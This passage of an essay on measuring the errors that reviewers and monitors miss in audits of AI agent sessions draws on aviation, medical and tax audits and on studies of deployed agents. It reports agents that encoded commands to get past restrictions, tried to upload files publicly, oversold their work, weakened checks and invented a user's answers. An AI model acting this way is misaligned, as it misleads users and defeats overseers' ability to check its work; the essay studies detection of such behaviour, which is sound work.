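That is close to the share that the crew missed, but not identical, because a crew that doesn't react may have noticed the error and decided that it didn't matter. The observer often cannot find out whether this happened. Under the US Air Force's rules, in the Air Force Safety Center's *LOSA Brochure*, there are no debriefings or interviews after the flight about what happened. LOSA observers do try to identify one kind of knowing error, called intentional noncompliance. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flights with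 more of it also had more mismanaged threats and errors, although they met about the same number of threats. Deliberate shortcuts are comparatively easy to see, so they may help an auditor decide where to look harder. In agent sessions, an auditor might use a supervisor's habit of approving actions without reading them in the same way.

Observer audits also show when in a flight errors occur. In an IranAir audit summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, 31% of errors occurred before take-off, 26.5% during descent, approach and landing, 9.5% while taxiing in and parking, and only 14% during the long cruise. The most frequent technical error was failing to cross-check as the procedures required. When the airline repeated the audit, every category of error had improved. Better training may explain this, but crews may also have learned what observers look for. The FAA, the US aviation regulator,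 also reports sizeable improvements at Continental Airlines after its audits.

Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry* describes a nearly silent observer whom the airline assigns to a flight at random. But crews may refuse, and if careless crews refuse more often, the audit will make the airline look safer than it is. Airlines also choose whether to take part, so random sampling within each participating airline does not produce a random sample of all airlines. When the Australian airline Regional Express joined the programme, its researchers wanted data from regional carriers to make their archive more representative, according to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator.

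### Who looks, and what they compare with

The four fields make different compromises:

| | Reviewer | Standard of truth | How they draw the sample | Effect of being observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The side that ran the search | The reviewers' own judgement of relevance | At random from the discarded documents | None, because the documents already exist |
| Tax | Government examiners | Tax law as the examiner applies it, scaled up to the best examiner | At random within groups of returns | None on the return under audit, but possibly on later ones |
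| Medicine | Usually nurses or pharmacists, then a physician | Evidence of harm in the patient's record | At random from discharged patients | None on past care, though staff may write records differently |
| Aviation | Trained observers in the cockpit | The observer's judgement, with a group checking the data afterwards | Random flights, but crews may refuse | Likely, because the observer is present |

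Of these four fields, only aviation audits work as it happens. Observers can see things that nobody writes down, such as a pilot failing to look at an instrument, but crews may fly more carefully because they know they are being watched. To reduce this effect, LOSA observers record no names or flight numbers, nobody is punished, and the pilots' association sponsors the audit jointly with management. These rules give crews less reason to change how they fly, but some will still be more careful than usual, so the number of errors that observers log is best treated as a minimum.

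Agent audits mostly work from logs, as hospital audits do from patient records. Reading a log afterwards can't change what the agent or the supervisor did, but it may change later sessions. Supervisors who know that auditors read 5% of sessions may watch more closely, or may leave the checking to the auditors. A company could find out by announcing the audit to half its teams at first and comparing the residual error rates. Log audits also share a weakness that Classen and colleagues identified in hospitals, which is that reviewers can find only what was recorded. An agent's log usually includes every command but not where the supervisor was looking, so auditors can establish that an error went uncorrected more firmly than they can establish why.

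The lawyers' arrangement has a conflict of interest. Deal Genius ran the search, decided which of the 2,397 sampled documents were relevant, and benefited from a low count. In a lawsuit, the opponent has a reason to object, and a court can appoint someone to settle the dispute. A team that audits its own agent usually has neither safeguard. Hospital inspectors avoid the conflict by judging the records themselves before asking the hospital what it had noticed. An agent audit can follow the same order, with reviewers from outside the team marking errors before they see any account from the agent's supervisors.

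## What records of deployed agents show and leave out

Hospital researchers and airlines look for unnoticed errors by reviewing randomly chosen cases. Most published studies of AI agents at work instead start from sessions in which a developer complained, a user grew frustrated or an employee refused an action. These studies are useful for learning what kinds of errors agents make, but they can measure missed errors only if their data could also include errors that drew no reaction.

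### Errors that developers objected to

The largest study of this kind, by Tang and colleagues, covers 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions in 1,639 code repositories. They combined 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves developers' chats with coding agents as text files. About 12,200 sessions took place in code editors and the rest in terminals.

GPT-5.4 extracted the episodes, reading each session as a whole and supporting each episode with quotations. Two experts checked a random 200 of the 16,118 episodes and accepted 93% as genuine. They also rated how completely the model had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

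That score is good for finding objections, but it doesn't measure errors that nobody objected to, which the method excludes on purpose. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit problems developers silently worked around, and that some kinds of problem are omitted more often than others. Developers tend to complain when an agent breaks an instruction or does more than they asked, but they often fix small bugs by hand. Faulty code was involved in 18% of episodes and broken instructions in 38%, so the data probably understate how common faulty code is relative to broken instructions. Tang and colleagues also cite an analysis of SWE-chat sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version, so developers discard or rewrite much of it, with or without telling the agent.

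The method also needs a later message in which the user could object. The data include 517 terminal sessions with OpenAI's Codex, with a median of one user message per session. At least half have no second message, so they look free of trouble whatever the agent did. These sessions are also the closest thing in the data to work a developer handed over and left alone.

Reusing the same pipeline to look for unnoticed errors would be difficult. To fit long sessions into the model's input, the researchers shortened each long agent turn to between 500 and 5,000 characters by removing the middle, and left the developers' messages whole. This works when the developer's complaint is the evidence, but an error that nobody mentioned could easily be in the text they removed.

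In 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. It corrected itself in only 3%, which is also partly explained by selecting episodes by complaint.

Episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, or developers may have objected less because they no longer looked as closely. The mix of sessions also changed, since terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, came mostly from the later months. A count of complaints can't distinguish between these explanations, just as an intervention log couldn't distinguish the careful Team A from the distracted Team B.

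### Users whose mood got worse

Users sometimes react to an error without identifying it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for ones in which the user's mood worsened. They then assessed whether something ChatGPT did wrong might have caused the change.

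One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without a backup. The user ran it and came back annoyed that all the data was gone. According to the judge, the mistake would have been hard to detect without the user's reply. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. The judges also found some problems that the users seemed unable to notice.

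Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were roughly twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. That makes them a sensible place to look, but it doesn't mean that they contain most of the violations. If a share *d* of conversations deteriorates and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, the share of all violations that a search of those conversations can reach is:

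2*d* / (1 + *d*)

The search can find at most 9.5% of the violations if 5% of conversations deteriorate, and at most a third if 20% do. The rest are in conversations that ended without any sign of displeasure.

To calculate the ratio, OpenAI must also have estimated how often violations occur in conversations that didn't deteriorate. That rate would be an elusion rate for this method, but Sheahan reports only the ratio. The method is also better suited to chat than to agents, because a person who leaves an agent to work for an hour may write nothing from which a judge could infer a mood.

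### Testing a classifier on errors that somebody noticed

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode works in two steps. A fast filter that errs towards blocking looks at each action first, and a slower step then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
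| 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is more informative than the 5.7% because the agents attempted those 52 actions during real work. It is also imprecise, with an exact confidence interval of 8% to 30%, based on about nine of the 52 actions getting through.

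Reading more actions of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not fix a more serious problem, verification bias, which arises when researchers check only the cases that somebody already suspected. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test set could not include actions that nobody noticed. Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure how well a test detects a disease but give the definitive examination only to patients who seemed ill.

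A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that agents overstepped 200 times, half of them in obvious ways and half in subtle ones. The classifier lets through 15% of the obvious actions and 60% of the subtle ones, and employees notice mainly the obvious ones:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that overstepped | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, noticed by an employee | 50 | 2 | 52 |
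| Noticed actions that the classifier lets through | 7.5 | 1.2 | 8.7 (17%) |
| All actions that the classifier lets through | 15 | 60 | 75 (37.5%) |

In the test on the 52 noticed actions, the classifier lets through 17%, but its actual rate is more than twice that. The bias can also go the other way. An employee may refuse an action over a subtle question about what they had authorised, and the classifier is weakest on such questions. If the 52 include many of these disputes, the true figure for all overstepping actions could be lower than 17%.

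The 10,000 real calls could help settle this. Anthropic used them to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless work, but the classifier allowed almost all of them, and a person could read a random sample of the allowed calls to see how many it should have blocked. This would take a lot of reading, because if one call in 1,000 oversteps, the whole set contains about ten such calls. Anthropic says the set of 52 is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody then has to capture and label it.

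The classifier's record also omits actions it never checks, such as file edits inside the project folder. Tang and colleagues found damage to a system in 1,372 episodes, and 76% of that damage was to code or to the task in progress. An agent can do much of this damage by editing project files, so a team that counted only blocked actions would probably overlook the most common kind.

### When the monitor finds everything that employees found

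A monitor that reads sessions afterward can flag problems that no person objected to. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 was reading 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning, and passing the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It had read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 sessions.

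The monitor looks for misalignment, not every kind of error. It caught agents that encoded their commands to get past restrictions and others that tried to upload files to the public internet, but it wasn't looking for mistakes such as a wrong total in a billing function. The 0.1% of traffic it didn't cover came mainly from local or unusual setups, but could still be thousands of sessions in a collection of this size.

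OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently. But employees may catch only the obvious cases, and a monitor that finds all of those may still miss most of the others. The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 20 cases, flagging all 20 would still be compatible with the monitor missing 14% of cases of the kind employees report.

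Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many cases two detectors both missed. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and return them to the lake, and the share of marked fish in the next catch shows roughly what share of all the fish they had marked. For errors, let M be the number that the monitor flags, E the number that employees report and B the number that both find. If the two detectors work independently, the estimated total is:

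N = M × E / B

Suppose the monitor flags 200 real errors and employees report 50, and 40 errors are in both groups. The monitor found 80% of the errors that employees reported. If those errors are typical, its 200 flags are 80% of all errors, so there are 250 in total. The monitor and employees together found 210, so both missed about 40.

Suppose the monitor flagged all 50, as OpenAI's monitor flagged everything employees had reported. The estimated total is then 200 × 50 / 50 = 200, so the monitor has apparently missed nothing. Even if the detectors are independent, zero is only the best estimate. A monitor that caught 94% of errors would still flag all 50 about one time in 20, so it could have missed about a dozen.

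Without independence, the estimate of zero can be badly wrong. Suppose that there are really 400 errors, some easy for anyone to see and some not:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Reported by employees | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Found by both | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The formula's three numbers are the same as before, so it again gives a total of 200 errors, with none missed. But there are another 200 errors that both the monitor and the employees missed. The formula treats the employees' reports as a random sample of all errors, but here they are a sample of the obvious ones.

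The size of the distortion depends on how closely the two detectors' strengths match. Let *a* be the monitor's chance of flagging a particular error and *b* the chance that an employee reports it. If neither detector influences the other on a given error, then on average:

estimated total ≈ true total × (mean of *a* × mean of *b*) / (mean of *a* × *b*)

In the example, the mean of *a* is 0.5 and the mean of *b* is 0.125, so their product is 0.0625. The mean of *a* × *b* is 0.125, because employees report only errors that the monitor always flags. The estimate is therefore half the true total. The estimate is too low whenever the same errors are easy for both detectors to catch, and too high when each detector tends to catch errors the other misses.

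A person and a monitor reviewing agent sessions probably tend to catch and miss the same errors. Both will notice a deleted database, and both are likely to pass a plausible figure that the agent took from the wrong column. Reading a random sample of the sessions that neither flagged avoids the assumption that they detect errors independently, but errors may be rare in those sessions. If 200 missed errors were spread over 100,000 such sessions, with no more than one per session, a random sample of 400 would have a 45% chance of containing none of them.

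OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), a later account of its monitoring, describes four automated layers: probes that measure the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what the layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to get past it, and audits current internal traffic.

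Recorded incidents, like Anthropic's 52 actions, include only what somebody noticed. Simulated attacks avoid this limit but cover only the failures that people thought to simulate. An audit of current traffic can find errors that nobody noticed or imagined, if reviewers also read sessions in which no layer found anything.

### An X-ray experiment with every message logged

Scientists at several American laboratories went further than most companies in recording who noticed what. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), a team of Claude Code agents mapped films of tiny crystals with an X-ray beam. One scientist instructed a lead agent, which passed work to four specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Three experiments took more than 50 active hours.

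Afterwards, an audit system built on Claude Opus 5.5 went through all the messages and looked for corrections. For each one, it traced who had introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. It found 392 corrections. In the 145 cases where a specialist agent had introduced the error, these participants caught it:

| Who caught the specialist agent's error | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
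|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 3 (12.5%) | 8 (12.5%) | 15 (26%) |
| The agent that made the error | 8 | 14 | 17 |
| The lead agent | 12 | 31 | 23 |
| Another specialist agent | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 64 | 57 |

The scientist may have missed a larger share of specialist errors than the 74% to 87.5% implied by the table, because an error enters the log only when somebody corrects it. Errors that everyone missed are absent. If the third experiment had contained another 57 errors that everyone missed, the scientist's share would have been 13% instead of 26%. Apart from any mistakes by the audit system, the scientist's percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on the share of all specialist errors that the scientist caught.

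These figures don't measure inattention either. When an agent quickly caught its own error or another agent's, the scientist had no need to step in and may have noticed the error without writing anything. Between 32% and 41% of all corrections needed only a clarification, such as withdrawing a mistaken diagnosis, and few of those would have warranted an interruption. The samples are also small, so the exact confidence interval for the first experiment's 3 in 24 is 3% to 32%.

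The log is more useful for learning what kinds of errors a person finds. The scientist often caught problems by looking at the plots and asking whether they made physical sense. In the third experiment, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. The scientist saw on a plot that the measured points were still on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. Agents more often found errors by reading code and logs. If people and automated monitors had such different strengths everywhere, capture–recapture would overestimate the number of missed errors instead of underestimating it.

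The findings come from one scientist at one instrument, and the people who built the system also audited it. To check the audit, a human annotator reviewed a sample of 21 corrections and confirmed 18 in full, including who had introduced, caught and fixed the error. Two OpenAI models reviewed all 392 corrections and confirmed 84% and 79% of them. These checks covered only corrections the audit had found, so they don't show how many it missed.

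### Reading sessions whether or not anyone objected

No company or research group appears to have published a random audit in which people read uninterrupted agent sessions and counted the missed errors. In the nearest equivalent, described in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce had an AI judge read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own staff. The judge read each session whether or not the user had complained.

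The judge looked for overselling and evasion of monitoring. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe its work is more complete or better tested than the log supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a review or check without permission. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

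| Severe cases | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

A session can contain both behaviours, so between about 2% and 4% of the SWE-chat sessions had at least one severe case. The large difference between the two columns is a reason not to apply either figure to another team. The users, tasks and models all differed, and Zhang cautions that comparisons between models are unreliable for the same reason.

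These percentages are not residual error rates, because the 8,600 sessions include many in which a person intervened. The rubric, the judge's written instructions, includes a severe case in which an agent was supposed to interview the user about product decisions. The question tool was broken and returned empty answers sixteen times. The agent invented an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions. The user noticed and asked where the answers had come from, but the error still counts because the rubric fixes the verdict at the moment of the misleading claim. That rule keeps a later repair from excusing an error, but it also counts caught errors together with missed ones.

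The rates may also leave out many errors. They cover only two behaviours, and an agent that misreads a request and reports honestly on the wrong work has done neither. Transluce mainly wanted to avoid false alarms. According to the fuller version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce's researchers tried the rubric on 100 randomly chosen sessions and rewrote it after spot-checking the cases that the judge had called severe. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it. Both steps remove false alarms, but neither looks for severe errors in the sessions that the judge passed. Only a small set of hand-labelled sessions could have revealed those. How well AI models review sessions is a separate question, which requires a comparison with people who have read the same sessions.

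Existing data could bring researchers closer to a count of missed errors. Tang and colleagues released their labels with information on each session, so researchers could compare the two studies' results on the SWE-chat sessions they share. Sessions in which Transluce's judge found a severe case but Tang and colleagues found no objection from the developer would be good candidates for missed errors. People would still have to read them, since a developer may have fixed the problem without telling the agent.

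## Errors made by the reviewers themselves

The interval for 12 errors in 400 sessions, 1.6% to 5.2%, does not account for errors that reviewers overlook or for false alarms. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of real errors they find, and their false alarm rate is the share of error-free sessions they wrongly mark as containing an error.

Even a low false alarm rate can distort an audit of a good agent, because most of the sessions are clean. Suppose 4 of 400 sessions contain an error, and a reviewer has 60% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. On average, the reviewer marks 2.4 of the four bad sessions and about four clean ones, so more than half of the marked sessions contain no error.

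### Correcting the observed rate

The share of sessions that reviewers mark is a mixture of errors they found and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

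true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 60% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, the 12 errors marked in 400 sessions give a corrected rate of (0.03 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.02/0.59, which is about 3.4%. At that rate, between 13 and 14 of the 400 sessions contain an error. Reviewers find about eight of these and wrongly mark about four clean sessions, for a total of 12. The corrected rate is close to the original 3% only because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out.

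With a 3% false alarm rate, the corrected rate is zero, because reviewers would mark 12 sessions on average even if all 400 were clean. The table shows the corrected rate for other combinations:

| False alarm rate | Sensitivity 40% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates span a wider range than the sampling interval, and reading more sessions would not help choose between them. If the false alarm rate were 4%, the formula would give a negative rate, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists as one of the method's main limitations. A negative result means either that reviewers happened to raise fewer false alarms than usual or that the team has overestimated their usual rate.

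A second reviewer can remove false alarms by rereading only the 12 marked sessions. If that reviewer confirms eight, the confirmed rate is 2%, and dividing by 60% sensitivity gives an estimated error rate of 3.3%. The team then has to measure only sensitivity, provided that the second reviewer doesn't reject real errors.

### Uncertainty in the two inputs

A team can only estimate its reviewers' sensitivity and false alarm rate. Suppose it tests them on 50 sessions with a known error and 200 clean sessions, and they find 30 of the errors and wrongly mark two of the clean sessions. The exact 95% confidence intervals are then 45% to 74% for sensitivity and 0.1% to 3.6% for the false alarm rate.

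If the team treats the 60% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate as certain and corrects only the ends of the sampling interval, it gets 0.9% to 7.1%. The lower end is misleading because the test is compatible with a 3% false alarm rate, at which all 12 marked sessions could be false alarms.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation to account for uncertainty about the reviewer's error rates. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Each repetition of the simulation draws a new sample of papers, along with a sensitivity and a specificity from the ranges consistent with these results. It then applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the estimate for GPT-5.4's errors. The middle 95% of the 10,000 results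 form the interval.

For the 12 errors in 400 sessions, the same method gives an interval of roughly 0% to 7.5%. Reading 1,600 sessions instead of 400 would narrow the interval by only about a quarter, because the uncertainty about false alarms would remain. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) analysed a disease survey with an uncorrected rate of 1.5% and an interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. Allowing for test errors widened the interval to between 0.20% and 3.50%, nearly four times the original width.

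Because false alarms matter so much when errors are rare, a team should test reviewers on more clean sessions than faulty ones. The simulations in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) similarly use 60 people to measure a test's sensitivity and 300 to measure its specificity.

Simulation still relies on the assumption that reviewers perform as well in the audit as they did in the test. One reason they might not is that errors are usually much rarer in the audit.

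### Why people miss rare errors

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in images somewhat like X-rays of baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff replicated this in 2007 in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with people looking for tools among other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did.

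Other participants in that study could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 10% of the rarest targets. Many misses had therefore come from pressing the wrong key too quickly, which is easy to do when people spend less than three seconds on each image. A reviewer who spends several minutes on an agent session is unlikely to make that mistake.

Breast screening is a closer comparison, because radiologists take longer over each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the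 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from other objects whether targets were rare or common, but they were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, so their misses tend to rise and their false alarms to fall. This shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish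 striking results.

This pattern can distort the Rogan–Gladen correction if a team tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the sessions contain an error. Suppose the reviewers have 80% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate on the test, but 60% and 1% in the real audit, where errors are rare. If they flag 3% of the audited sessions, the team would use the test figures to estimate an error rate of 1.3% instead of 3.4%. The test's higher sensitivity and higher false alarm rate both lower the estimate.

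Rarity can also affect judgement in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. Reviewers of agent sessions both search for errors and judge whether each one warranted an intervention. After weeks of clean sessions, the same reviewer might overlook a serious error and start marking trivial ones, so a team can't assume that its reviewers will err in only one direction.

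Reviewers may be especially likely to miss rare kinds of error. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 3% of an agent's sessions contain some error, a specific kind, such as a leaked password, may appear in only one session in several thousand. Boredom may be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and traced most of their missed rare targets to lapses of attention.

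### Experts checking an AI's judgements

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts would notice bad judgements by an AI. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted.

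The experts rejected the 26 planted scores 44% of the time. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were correct. Larger errors were easier to catch:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The 44% may overstate how well the experts detect errors, since Dong and colleagues excluded eight other planted scores, for example because checking the error required knowledge from outside the video. Scoring a video is also more subjective than checking whether an agent deleted the wrong file, so the figures don't transfer directly to agent sessions. But they can illustrate the effect of false alarms on an audit. If 3% of 400 sessions contained an error, reviewers with a 44% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate would find about five of the 12 bad sessions and wrongly mark about 39 clean ones.

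### Reviewers who use AI help

Reviewers facing a long log may ask an AI to suggest answers or summarise the evidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others asked whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. A committee of three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

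The study tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows how often the committees were right:

| | No AI help | Three possible answers | Question divided up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
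| Questions that Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Questions that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe agent plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people with help did better on the questions the AI got right. A team that checked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would therefore have seen little harm from the AI, even though the reviewers corrected far fewer of its mistakes.

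The results for agent plans are the most relevant to an audit. People with AI help recognised fewer unsafe plans but were more accurate on safe ones, so both their sensitivity and their false alarm rate fell. A team that tests its reviewers without AI help and then gives them an assistant would use the wrong values for both rates in the correction.

Some of the difference may come from the people rather than the assistance. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and couldn't show that they had assigned participants at random. Only 11 people judged the agent plans without help. The researchers also chose datasets on which AI models often fail, so the overall effect might look better on easier questions. Still, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors with both kinds of help, even though the two used different models and methods.

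### Planting errors in the review queue

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to put sessions with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers mark. To make such a session, a team can take one that a careful reading found clean, change one step into a mistake, and let the agent continue from there so that the later steps fit. The team can measure false alarms by adding unaltered clean sessions to the same queue. It must remove all the test sessions before calculating the residual error rate.

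Reviewers can also be tested on real errors that came to light later. Some of the mammograms that Evans and colleagues inserted dated from one or two years before the patient's diagnosis, when a radiologist had passed them as normal. The equivalent for agents is a session whose error surfaced weeks afterwards, perhaps through a customer complaint. These sessions are realistic but open to verification bias, because they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

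Airports already test security staff with planted errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

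About 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. In the last six months of the study, the number needed rose to 189, because most screeners were finding nearly all the projected threats and their scores differed less. A reliability of 0.9, which is more suitable for decisions about individuals, required 357 to 728 projected threats per screener. An audit with 50 planted errors can give a rough estimate of a team's sensitivity, but it is too small to rank the team's reviewers reliably.

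The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did well on projected threats were also more likely to find these items, so their scores were useful. But in 1,184 covert tests, screeners found only 79% of the items, a lower rate than for projected threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real ones.

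One explanation is that projected threats sometimes look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which raised its detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate for projected threats would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through solid objects were no easier to find than others.

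Reviewers can also recognize a planted error in an agent's log by its inconsistency with later steps, for example if someone changes a total but a later step still shows the old figure. Letting the agent continue from the altered step avoids this. Choosing which errors to plant is probably harder, since people can plant only mistakes they have thought of. If reviewers find 80% of planted errors but 60% of real ones, with a 1% false alarm rate, the team will correct an observed error rate of 3% to 2.5% when it should be 3.4%. The correction therefore can't be relied on to account for every error that reviewers miss.

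Planted errors can also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to look for a T or an O among similar letters, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were the same letter, people found that letter more often in the real trials but got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often in the extra trials. If a team plants only deleted files, its reviewers may get better at finding deleted files but still overlook misread requests. A team should therefore plant the kinds of error it expects, including subtle ones, and report sensitivity for each kind where it has enough cases.

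Planting many errors at once would also make errors much more common. If 12 of 400 real sessions contain an error, adding 50 sessions with planted errors raises the share from 3% to about 14%. Reviewers may then find more real errors, but their sensitivity will probably fall again when the planting stops. Planting 12 errors in each quarterly audit would keep the share to about 6% and provide nearly 50 planted errors a year.

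### Second readings

Instead of planting errors, a team can have a stronger reviewer reread some of the sessions that the first reviewer passed. This reviewer should have more time, permission to run the agent's code and access to outside records such as mail logs. The errors found this way are real ones from the team's own work.

Suppose the first reviewer marks 12 of 400 sessions and a check confirms errors in eight. A stronger reviewer then rereads 100 of the other 388, chosen at random, and finds errors in two. That implies about eight more sessions with errors among the 388, so the first reviewer found about half. Because the second reviewer found only two, the exact interval for the share of unmarked sessions with errors is wide, from 0.2% to 7.0%, and the first reviewer's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 23% to 89%. Testing the same reviewer on 50 planted errors would give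 a much narrower interval, though planted errors may be less realistic.

A stronger reviewer also misses errors, and these stay uncounted, as they do in the tax authority's detection controlled estimation. According to Becker and colleagues, evidence is mixed on whether a second reading finds more of the rare targets. Inserting test cases into the reviewer's work isn't clearly better, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that doing this with radiologists did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram.

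### Why agreement is not accuracy

Teams often check their reviewers by giving two of them the same sessions and measuring how often they agree. Neither reviewer should see the other's verdict. Raw agreement is nearly useless when errors are rare, because two reviewers who never mark an error agree on every session.

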